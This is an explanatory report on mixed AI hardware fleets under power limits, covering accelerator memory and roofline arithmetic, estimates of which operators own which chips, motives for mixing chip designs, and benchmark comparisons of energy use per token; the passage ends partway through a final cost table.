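# Mixed AI hardware and the power limits on AI computing

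## From electricity to AI output: basic terms and arithmetic

AI data centres are buildings, or campuses of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Accelerators, chips that do the models' arithmetic quickly, do most of the computing. Until recently, "accelerator" nearly always meant a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), but Google, Amazon and some smaller firms now run their own chips alongside them. An operator that uses accelerators of several designs or generations has a mixed fleet.

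These fleets are growing while electricity is hard to get quickly. *AI energy use*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts (GW) in late 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes companies that could not get enough grid connections and turned to generating power on site, mostly from natural gas. How much AI work each gigawatt supports depends on the chips it powers and what they are doing.

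### Chips and their memory

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight accelerators by describing each in terms of the same parts: compute cores with a little private memory, a larger on-chip memory that the cores share, and, in most designs, external memory. On-chip memory is SRAM, which is very fast but takes up so much silicon that a chip can hold little of it. External memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies next to the processor and holds far more than SRAM but is slower. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia GPU that became the industry's standard for comparison, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM and reads it at 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's specification sheet.

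A very large buyer may prefer a custom accelerator that it designs itself or has designed for it. According to Epoch AI, Google sets the architecture of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Google also supplies TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amazon's custom accelerator is Trainium.

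Some specialised inference chips rely on SRAM instead of HBM. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recount that Cerebras and Groq both tried to do without external memory, but had to add it later because language models soon outgrew what fits on a chip. The less memory each chip has, the more chips a model needs. Golden and colleagues calculate that hosting Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, takes from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on the memory each one has.

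### Training, prefill and decode

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. During training, accelerators run huge quantities of text through the model and adjust the weights after each batch. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 operations. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests.

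Each request passes through two phases. In prefill the model reads the whole prompt at once. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, because every new token depends on the ones before it. Reprocessing the entire text at each step would be very wasteful, so the system saves two sets of intermediate results for every earlier token, its keys and its values, in what engineers call the KV cache. Decode then reads the cache again for every token it writes. Patel and Singh give its size for one user as:

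KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 8B is a small open model whose 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB at 16 bits each. Its key-value cache takes up 0.54 GB at a context of 4,096 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000 tokens, which is more than the model itself. Cache size also depends heavily on model design. GPT-3 keeps separate keys and values for every attention head, so it would need 618 GB at 128,000 tokens, though that is far beyond the context it could accept. Newer models share keys and values between heads largely to avoid such large caches.

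### The roofline rule

A chip can run short of arithmetic or of memory speed. Which of the two happens depends on the arithmetic intensity of the task, meaning the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. The roofline rule gives the ceiling:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from its memory, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte. Faster memory speeds up only workloads that do fewer operations per byte than this, because they leave some of the arithmetic units idle waiting for data. The ratio for Google's TPU v5e is about 240, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

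Most of the work in a language model consists of applying weights to tokens. Applying one weight to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes. A chip that reads a weight once and applies it to *n* tokens therefore has an intensity of about *n* operations per byte. During prefill *n* is in the thousands, but during decode it is only the number of users being served at once.

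In the following cases, Llama 3 8B runs on a single H100 with 4,096 tokens of context per user. The calculations leave out the arithmetic of attention, which is small at this context length.

| | Prefill, one prompt | Decode, 1 user | Decode, 64 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per step | 66 trillion | 0.016 trillion | 1.02 trillion |
| Time for the arithmetic | 66 ms | 0.016 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Data to move | about 16.5 GB | 16.5 GB | 50 GB |
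| Time to move it | 4.9 ms | 4.9 ms | 15 ms |
| Limit | arithmetic | memory | memory |
| Tokens per second, at most | 62,000 read | 200 written | 4,250 written |
| Share of peak speed, at most | 100% | 0.3% | 7% |

Serving 64 users together lets the chip read the weights once for all of them, which raises output about twentyfold. But each user needs a separate cache, so the chip must also move more data, and it still reaches only 7% of its peak arithmetic speed. This percentage is called utilisation. The table's figures are upper limits because they assume that reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly. Even on heavy arithmetic, an H100 usually reaches only 80–85% of its advertised peak, according to the same textbook chapter.

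Memory also limits how many users the chips can serve at once. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the example of LLaMA 2-13B, an older model, running on eight TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context. Of the batch sizes it tests, the largest that fits is 16 users, with a theoretical maximum of 788 tokens a second. With a cache one-fifth the size, the same chips can fit 64 users, and the maximum rises to about 3,760 tokens a second.

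*SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports that halving an H100's cores in simulation increased decode delay by only 22%. A pure roofline would predict almost no slowdown, so the rule is an approximation, but the result broadly agrees with the table. It also explains the interest in disaggregated inference, which runs prefill and decode, or smaller parts of the model, on separate groups of chips. Ma and Patterson say that the two phases already often run on different servers.

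### Power, energy and what reaches the chips

Power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts or gigawatts (GW), and energy is measured in watt-hours or terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW continuously uses 8.76 TWh in a year. Patel and Singh quote the International Energy Agency's figure of 485 TWh for all the world's data centres in 2025 and its projection of about 950 TWh for 2030. The 2025 figure is equivalent to an average draw of 55 GW.

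Converting capacity to energy requires an assumption about how much of the capacity is used. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a 1 GW site would use about 5.3–7 TWh a year. Published totals differ partly because of this assumption. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the Agency's estimates with much higher ones from S&P Global, which start from installed capacity and so depend on the level of use the modellers assume.

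Site planning depends on provisioned power, the electrical capacity that an operator reserves for equipment, whether or not the equipment draws it. A site can draw power from the grid only after interconnection, which is the process of study, approval and construction that connects it. Some data centres can also offer flexible demand, the ability to cut their draw from the grid for short periods on request.

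A data centre's power figure can refer to different quantities, and confusing them easily produces a twofold error.

- Thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the most that a single chip can draw continuously. For an H100 it is up to 700 watts.
- IT power covers all the computing equipment, including ordinary processors, storage and network switches. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' TDP by 1.82 for H100 servers, which gives 1,274 watts per chip.
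- Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a peak "power usage effectiveness" of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site. An H100 then accounts for 1,530 to 1,780 watts.

By this calculation, a whole site needs 2.2 to 2.5 times the TDP of its H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses "roughly twice". TDP is a ceiling, and how close a chip comes to it depends on the design and the task. Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia GPUs drew 45–60% of TDP in decode, compared with 75–100% for Cerebras, SambaNova and AMD's MI300.

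### From one gigawatt to useful output

Five factors connect a site's power supply to the work it delivers:

useful output per second = facility power × share reaching the chips × operations per joule × utilisation × output per operation

The units cancel, since a watt is one joule per second. Useful output can mean tokens, finished replies or progress on a training run. Output per operation depends on the model and its software, and it is the hardest factor to measure because tokens from weak and strong models are not equivalent. The factors in the identity must also be defined consistently. If facility power means capacity and operations per joule means peak speed divided by TDP, then utilisation has to account for all the time that chips spend idle or waiting for memory.

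A 1 GW site that draws twice its chips' TDP has 500 megawatts (MW) for chips, enough for about 714,000 H100s at 700 watts each. An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second in ordinary dense calculation. Nvidia lists twice that, 3,958 trillion, but that figure relies on skipping zeros in a regular pattern. At the dense rate, each chip performs up to 2.8 trillion operations per joule it uses, and the site peaks at 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second.

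Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot reply takes about 100 trillion operations. At an assumed 10% utilisation, the site could produce 1.4 million replies a second, using 0.2 watt-hours for each. This rough result is within a factor of three of Ostrovsky's energy figure, which is 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Training uses more of the chips' capacity. At an assumed 30% utilisation, the same site would perform 10^26 operations in just under three days.

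Analysts usually add up different chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. One reason is that it does not include memory bandwidth, which matters in the decode cases above.

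The round numbers in the example can be checked against a real site, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle fills with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. If its peak overhead is 1.4, Epoch AI's default assumption outside the largest cloud companies, its facility power is about 1.15 GW. That is roughly 883,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, compared with 714,000 in the example. H100s under the same overheads would provide only 561,000, so the newer chips provide over 50% more computing per watt.

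The ratio is different again for Amazon, which mainly deploys Trainium chips. Epoch AI's figures imply 0.79 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, compared with 1.24 million at Abilene. All of these figures are estimates. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives their error as within a factor of 1.4 either way in about 80% of cases. The comparison between sites is somewhat more reliable than the totals, because Epoch AI usually calculates a site's computing from its power or the reverse, so an error in one carries over to the other.

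Choosing different chips changes operations per joule, and matching chips to tasks changes utilisation. Memory traffic affects both. Patel and Singh cite figures showing that fetching eight bytes from external memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for a calculation, but those values describe an old 45-nanometre process. Ma and Patterson's rough estimate for a current HBM stack, 40 watts at 1,638 GB a second, works out to about 200 picojoules for eight bytes. The gap is smaller than the older figures suggest, but still large enough that a chip that moves less data can do more work with the same power.

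Whether any of this raises total output depends on the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output at a given time. A 10% gain in operations per joule allows 10% more computing when power is the binding constraint, but mostly leaves electricity unused when chips are.

### Four levels of mixing

Mixing hardware can mean several things, with very different technical demands. In the loosest form, a company uses different chip designs for separate sites or products, and chips of different designs never have to exchange data. OpenAI has Nvidia systems at Abilene and, as Golden and colleagues note, plans for 6 GW of AMD GPUs. The main difficulty at this level is that engineers have to adapt software to each design.

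Different chip designs on one campus share a power supply and perhaps a cooling system, though each can still run its own jobs. Epoch AI assumes that a Google data centre that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7. It infers this mix from the chips Google owned around that time, not from observing the site.

Mixing chips within one inference service couples them more tightly, because a single request moves from one kind of chip to another. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025), a chip-design study, cites Splitwise, a system that pairs H100s with the older A100. The chips that handle prefill have to send the KV cache to the chips that handle decode. For Llama 3 8B, that cache is 0.54 GB for every 4,096-token prompt.

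When different types of chips share a training run, they work on the same update to the same model. They must combine their results at each of thousands of steps, so the slowest chip delays the rest unless the software gives it less work.

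## Which companies run mixed fleets, and their reasons

### How mixed the world's AI hardware is

GPUs take 80% of accelerator revenue but provide a smaller share of the world's AI computing, because they cost more per operation than Google's and Amazon's chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's share of all AI chips sold in recent years had fallen to about 65% by the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs had reached 18%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales by then at over 13 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total of roughly 20 million. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips are equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s. AMD and China's Huawei supplied most of the rest.

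The American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google had about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and was the only one of the five that did not get most of its capacity from Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

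The mix changed further in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, around 65% more than in the second, and their total capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, 2026) attributes capacity growing faster than the number of chips to a shift towards more powerful chips. That quarter's shipments equalled more than half of the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that quarterly sales of AI computing capacity from all designers take about nine months to double, so TPUs probably gained share.

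### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Most designers do not publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from money. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Custom accelerators made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for $12 billion. To turn spending into chips, Epoch AI needs a price, which it gets from the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging:

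price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $4,800 to make would sell for $12,000 at a 60% margin. The weakest input is the mix of TPU generations in each quarter, about which Google publishes little.

Nvidia reports its revenue in more detail, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given shipment totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. To divide Nvidia's sales among owners, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud and internet customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It then splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending.

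Most of the resulting 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate, and revisions can be just as large. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36% after changing its assumptions about TPU generations, although the chip count rose only 5%. In March it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had published a figure.

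The totals also include chips that are not running yet. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the capacity Google owned at the end of 2025, and 74% of Meta's, was in operation.

### Four operators

The table shows Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, with 90% ranges. Google and Meta own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs, so part of Anthropic's capacity also appears in Google's total.

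| Operator | Million H100-equivalents | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 owned (4.3–5.9) | 75% TPU, 25% Nvidia |
| Meta | 2.3 owned (1.9–2.8) | 80% Nvidia, 20% AMD, own chips not counted |
| OpenAI | 1.7 used (1.3–2.2) | Mostly Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1.2 used (0.8–1.7) | About half Trainium2, the rest TPU and Nvidia |

Even Google's own chips are mixed, because it has usually produced a cheaper TPU for inference alongside a larger one for training. Peddie (2026), in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*, reports that Google went from a new TPU every two years to two in one year, and that its head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, expects the pace to increase. Production shipments of the TPU 8i began in the summer of 2026. Google still buys GPUs on a large scale, and by August 2024 it had reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, worth about $15 billion.

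Anthropic has the most varied fleet of the four. Trainium2 chips accounted for an estimated 52% of its power at the end of 2025, much of it at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, where about 700,000 of them were running. The estimate of Anthropic's total power, 1.4 GW, is less reliable than most because it comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors.

Anthropic's newer deals lean towards TPUs. Broadcom says Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips in late 2025 and early 2026, and it plans to supply 1 GW of them during 2026. Epoch AI converts that into roughly 600,000 chips. A further agreement covers about 3.5 GW from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Michael Parekh, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale ties about $400 billion of its computing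 commitments to TPUs. But in 2026 Anthropic also began renting from SpaceX and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that uses mainly Nvidia GPUs, so it is adding suppliers without dropping Nvidia.

Meta buys GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD and has also deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of its totals. Nvidia and AMD together sold at least eight models of data-centre GPU in 2025, not counting those for China, and Meta, as a large customer of both, probably has to deploy several new types each year. It has also signed deals to rent capacity from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, and the research firm SemiAnalysis names it as a big TPU customer. Broadcom is producing a newer custom chip for Meta, and shipments are rising, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

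OpenAI had the least mixed fleet of the four companies at the end of 2025, but its plans differ the most from its existing fleet. By its own account, it had 1.9 GW of capacity then, nearly all of it using Nvidia hardware. It has agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD GPUs, more than three times that capacity. Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and OpenAI said in October 2026 that it also planned to buy TPUs.

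The planned chips are not yet working. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. However, the first $35 billion, which closed in June 2026, covers only Anthropic's current 1 GW. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips* calls the financing of the largest deals murky.

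### Why operators mix

Companies announce purchases more often than they explain them. Most of the motives below therefore rest on prices, specifications and buying patterns.

**Scarce supply.** Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing capacity to meet demand, even with the hyperscalers' capital spending on course for nearly $700 billion that year. An operator that cannot get enough of its preferred chip can use another or leave its data centre partly empty. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI said Google has to deploy large numbers of GPUs because "they don't have enough TPUs to fill up their data centers". Google has also become a customer of SpaceX's data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which suggests that the world's largest owner of AI chips does not have enough of its own.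 The buying pattern is well documented, but the explanation comes from the analyst, not Google.

A second supplier helps an individual buyer more than it helps the industry, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all need advanced logic chips, HBM and advanced packaging. Epoch AI tracks each designer's share of world capacity for all three. If packaging is what limits production, an order for TPUs can shift capacity from another designer to Google without adding much to the total number of accelerators.

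**Supplier margins and bargaining power.** Nvidia sells its GPUs at several times what they cost to make. Epoch AI's cost and price estimates allow a rough comparison with custom chips:

| Chip | Cost to make | Price to the operator | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, in GB200 systems | $5,700–7,300 | $33,000–42,000 | $13,000–16,600 |
| Google TPUv7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $4,300–6,400 |
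| Amazon Trainium2 | no separate estimate | about $4,000 | about $6,100 |

The B200 and the TPUv7 cost fairly similar amounts to produce, so most of the price gap is margin. The comparison somewhat overstates the cost advantage of custom chips, because Google and Amazon also pay the engineers who design them, and chip prices leave out most of the networking. A TPUv7 still costs 44% less per hour of use than a GB200, at a similar peak speed, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that includes more of the costs and is cited by Epoch AI.

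A credible alternative may also lower the price a company pays for the GPUs it still buys. SemiAnalysis argues that buyers gain from TPUs "even before turning one on". Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating the market. The largest buyers already pay 5–10% less for servers than smaller clouds do. Because the contracts are private, any estimate of how much of a discount comes from the threat of TPUs is an inference.

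Google and Amazon rent out much of their hardware, and Nvidia's chips remain the most popular choice among their cloud customers. Epoch AI therefore thinks neither company is likely to cut its Nvidia purchases sharply, however good its own chips become. Customer demand can also reduce variety. Both companies considered offering AMD's GPUs on their clouds but decided against it because too few customers wanted them.

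Some companies run mixed fleets because different chips suit different work. Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* describes custom chips taking over predictable, high-volume jobs while GPUs handle work that needs flexibility. Google does design chips for particular work, with separate TPUs for inference and training. But the division is much less clean at Anthropic. Most of its 2025 computing budget went to research and training, and custom chips probably accounted for well over half of its power, so some of that changeable work almost certainly ran on Trainium or TPUs. Operators seldom publish which jobs run on which chips.

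A company that buys only from Nvidia still ends up with a mixed fleet if it grows for several years and keeps its older GPUs in service. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. Nearly half dated from 2023 and 2024, almost all of them H100s and H200s, but these provided only 29% of the company's computing capacity. CoreWeave's own figures support the count of GPUs from those two years, but Epoch AI assumes that the company will keep them, based on continued strong demand for older GPUs. OpenAI's long-term rental contracts also leave it with a mixed fleet. By Epoch AI's model, OpenAI has about three Hopper GPUs for every two Blackwells.

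An operator short of power has a reason to prefer chips that do more computing per watt, but not necessarily to run several kinds. Nvidia's GB200 systems, like those at Abilene, do much more computing per watt than H100s or the Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle. Google's recent TPUs fall in between, at about 1,010 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. An operator that had run out of power but could get new chips would have reason to replace its H100s.

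Anthropic's choice of chips suggests that power efficiency was not the deciding factor. If GB200s had filled all of its 1.4 GW, it would have had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of 1.2 million. It used Trainium2 anyway, presumably because the chips were available or cheap. Of the motives in this section, this one has the least evidence.

**Export controls in China.** American export rules are a documented cause of mixed fleets in China, because they determine which chips Nvidia and AMD may sell there. When the United States restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. The US government banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia followed with the H20, a much slower chip, which it could sell from February 2024 until a new ban in April 2025. AMD also made a model for China, the MI308X. Each change left Chinese companies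 with another type of chip, and during 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as their main source of computing capacity, at least by rated speed.

Smuggling makes the Chinese mix harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, while Nvidia had officially sold about 400,000 there since 2022. The ownership share of just over 5% excludes the smuggled chips. They may explain why a newer estimate from customs records, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, puts about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity in China, although it counts chips by location rather than owner.

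### The case for a uniform fleet

A company needs fewer machines to meet the same demand if the machines are interchangeable. Suppose a chatbot needs 60 racks of servers by day and 40 at night, while research jobs can use 40 by day and 60 at night. A hundred identical racks are enough for both. If the chatbot runs only on one design and the research only on another, the company needs 120 racks, and 20 are always idle. Software that runs on both designs removes the problem, but engineers have to write and maintain it for each design.

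Uniformity also simplifies operation, since staff have fewer kinds of server to install, monitor and repair. Nvidia's *Rationalizing a Mixed GPU Fleet for Inference-Heavy Workloads* (2026) argues that standardising makes management simpler and performance more consistent. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since the page recommends its own servers and software. The page gives no measurements comparing a uniform fleet with a mixed one. The 45,000-fold gain in energy efficiency it cites is a comparison between Nvidia's chips and those the company sold eight years earlier. Two of the systems it recommends, the HGX H100 and the GB200 NVL72, are themselves different server designs from different generations.

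Buying patterns are better evidence that a uniform fleet has value. CoreWeave, a cloud company, relies mainly on Nvidia chips, and it has good reason to stock the chips that its many customers' software already runs on. xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX has since taken over, also relied mainly on Nvidia. Its two large sites in Memphis had computing capacity equal to about 550,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025.

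A very large user can spread the cost of adapting its software over hundreds of thousands of chips. Anthropic, by far the largest user of Trainium outside Amazon, does this, and Google does it with TPUs. The custom accelerator business still depends on a handful of such buyers. Six customers accounted for most of the 221% rise in Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its latest reported quarter. For smaller companies, the savings on chips may not cover the extra engineering.

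## Speed and energy use of different chips on the same work

Adding a second kind of chip is worth the engineering effort only if the chip does enough work for its power use and cost. Peak speed is a poor guide to this because chips use much of their energy to move data.

### How memory and number formats affect energy use

Reading HBM takes far more energy than arithmetic, so a designer can save power by keeping data in SRAM, though it holds much less data. The table shows the difference, using specifications from Golden and colleagues. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

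| Chip | Memory for weights | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | HBM | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
| AMD MI300X | HBM | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 36 ms |
| Groq | SRAM | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| Cerebras CS-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms |

A model that filled an H100's memory and used every weight for every token could generate at most 42 tokens a second for a single user. Storing the weights in SRAM nearly removes that limit, but Groq's SRAM-based chips need about nine times the area of an H100 to reach the same peak speed. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, yet it has little more than half the memory capacity of an H100.

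Storing a weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it occupies and the data the chip has to move, and an H100 also calculates twice as fast in 8 bits. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a format on Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, that needs just over 3 bits per weight. Each weight is stored as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values shared by 512 weights. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would shrink from about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format to 1,090 GB, so its weights would fit in four Rubin GPUs instead of six. The chip turns the indices back into 8-bit numbers before multiplying, so the format reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. The loss of accuracy depends on how well the eight values fit the model's weights.

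### Eight platforms compared

Golden and colleagues, a team from Harvard and Meta, tested Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's Gaudi, and systems from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. They used three open models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Only the GPUs, the TPU and Gaudi ran all three models on hardware the team could access directly. For some of the other systems, the team had to time the manufacturers' online services.

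Power was harder to compare than speed because the team had to measure it differently on different machines. The GPUs and Gaudi have built-in sensors. For Cerebras and SambaNova, the team read the power distribution units that feed the machines, and for Groq it used figures from the compiler and a command-line tool. The SambaNova readings come from an older model, the SN-30, and there are none for the TPU. Some meters updated only every few minutes, so the team usually repeated each workload, took the peak reading and assumed the machine drew that much throughout, which tends to overstate energy use. A distribution unit also meters fans, pumps and power conversion, which a GPU's sensor leaves out, so the method probably makes Cerebras and SambaNova look somewhat more power-hungry relative to the GPUs than they are.

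The measurements for Llama-3.1-8B, as shares of each platform's thermal design power, were:

| Platform | Decode | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 50–60% | 20% |
| Intel Gaudi (first generation) | 45–60% | 30% |
| AMD MI300X | 80% | 20% |
| SambaNova SN-30 | 75% | 40% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 100% | 80% |

During prefill, every platform drew 75–100%. Nvidia's GPUs use much less power when waiting for memory, whereas the CS-3 draws the same power in prefill and decode. A high share does not necessarily mean high energy per token, because a fast machine finishes sooner.

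Idle power has a larger effect. Gaudi, SambaNova and Cerebras idle 10 to 60 percentage points above the GPUs, which wastes energy whenever requests are scarce. On these figures, a CS-3 that works a third of the time uses 2.6 times as much energy per token as one that works constantly. For an H100 doing decode, the factor is about 1.7. Golden and colleagues calculate that a CS-3 has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

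Running the same 8-billion-parameter model for few users, Cerebras took 23% as long per token as the H100, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%. The Groq and SambaNova results come from online services, which can spread a model over many chips. The model's 16-bit weights alone would fill 70 Groq chips. Software explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Turning off the H100's main optimisations made it up to 2.14 times slower, while six months of updates to Groq's software made no significant difference.

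The study also compares chips by calculation rather than measurement, dividing each chip's thermal design power by its peak speed. On this basis, a CS-3 would need 0.54 times the power of H100s with the same peak speed, and an MI300X would need 0.81 times. These ratios are rough because the study's list of peak speeds mixes number formats, giving the H100's 8-bit rate but the TPU v5e's 16-bit rate. A chip may also reach only a few per cent of its peak speed during decode.

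Several of the chips were already old when the study appeared in April 2026. The A100 dates from 2020, and the team used first-generation Gaudi because Amazon's cloud offered no other generation. The study included no Blackwell GPU, Trainium or recent TPU, so its ranking of products has become outdated faster than its findings about memory.

### Why Groq loses its advantage on large models

For larger models, Golden and colleagues calculated results instead of measuring them. They estimated each platform's delay and energy per token and identified the Pareto frontier, meaning the platforms that no other platform beat on both. With Llama-3.1-70B, one user and a context of 128,000 tokens, Groq is on the frontier for decode if communication between chips causes no delay. Once the calculation includes the communication that cannot overlap with other work, Groq is no longer on the frontier.

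The cause is the number of chips Groq needs. Its chips have by far the least memory of the eight platforms, so this model needs 576 of them, compared with as few as 2 accelerators on another platform. Working in parallel, the 576 chips could read the 140 GB of 16-bit weights in about three microseconds. But the model has 80 layers, and chips that share a layer must combine their results before the next layer can start. One microsecond of communication per layer would add 80 microseconds, so the fast memory would make little difference to the total time. Cerebras needs only four wafers for the same weights and passes results from one to the next.

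When the study tested matrix multiplication on its own, outside a full model, Groq was 14 times as fast as an H100. It also drew up to 19 times as much power as other platforms on that operation, so it did not save energy in proportion to its speed.

The study also reports that moving a byte across a Cerebras wafer takes 34,454 times less energy than moving it between H100s, and 2.74 times less than between Groq chips. It is well established that data should stay on one piece of silicon where possible, but the first ratio is hard to accept. Together, the two ratios imply that Groq's links are over 12,000 times as efficient as Nvidia's, which suggests that the H100 measurement included power used for other things. The printed formula also divides power by time, although energy is power multiplied by time.

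Cerebras has a different weakness, which is serving many users at once. In the same modelling, it is the best choice at small batch sizes, but as batches grow it falls off the frontier, sooner in prefill than in decode, and SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU move onto it. Batched users share each read of the weights, so memory speed matters less and capacity matters more. By the KV cache formula given earlier, one user with 128,000 tokens of context on Llama-3.1-70B needs about 42 GB, which is nearly all the memory on a wafer or about half the memory of an H100. The frontier also changes with model size. For Llama-3.1-405B, it includes the CS-3, H100 and MI300X even with one user.

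### Output per megawatt and per dollar in late 2026

The most detailed recent measurements come from InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on more than 1,000 chips. It plots each system's total output against the speed at which each user receives tokens, called interactivity. It has also reported tokens per provisioned megawatt since its first version, introduced in *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025). The power figure is estimated rather than metered, so a GPU's score does not improve when it draws only half its rated power during decode.

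SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with AMD's MI355X on GLM 5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model. The workload replays real coding sessions in which an AI agent calls tools and builds up a long history. The token counts include prompt tokens, most of which are read from the KV cache.

| Tokens per second per user | GB300, million tokens/s per MW | MI355X, million tokens/s per MW | GB300, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens |
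|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 8.1 | 4.6 | $0.037 | $0.043 |
| 177 | 4.5 | 2.7 | $0.067 | $0.073 |
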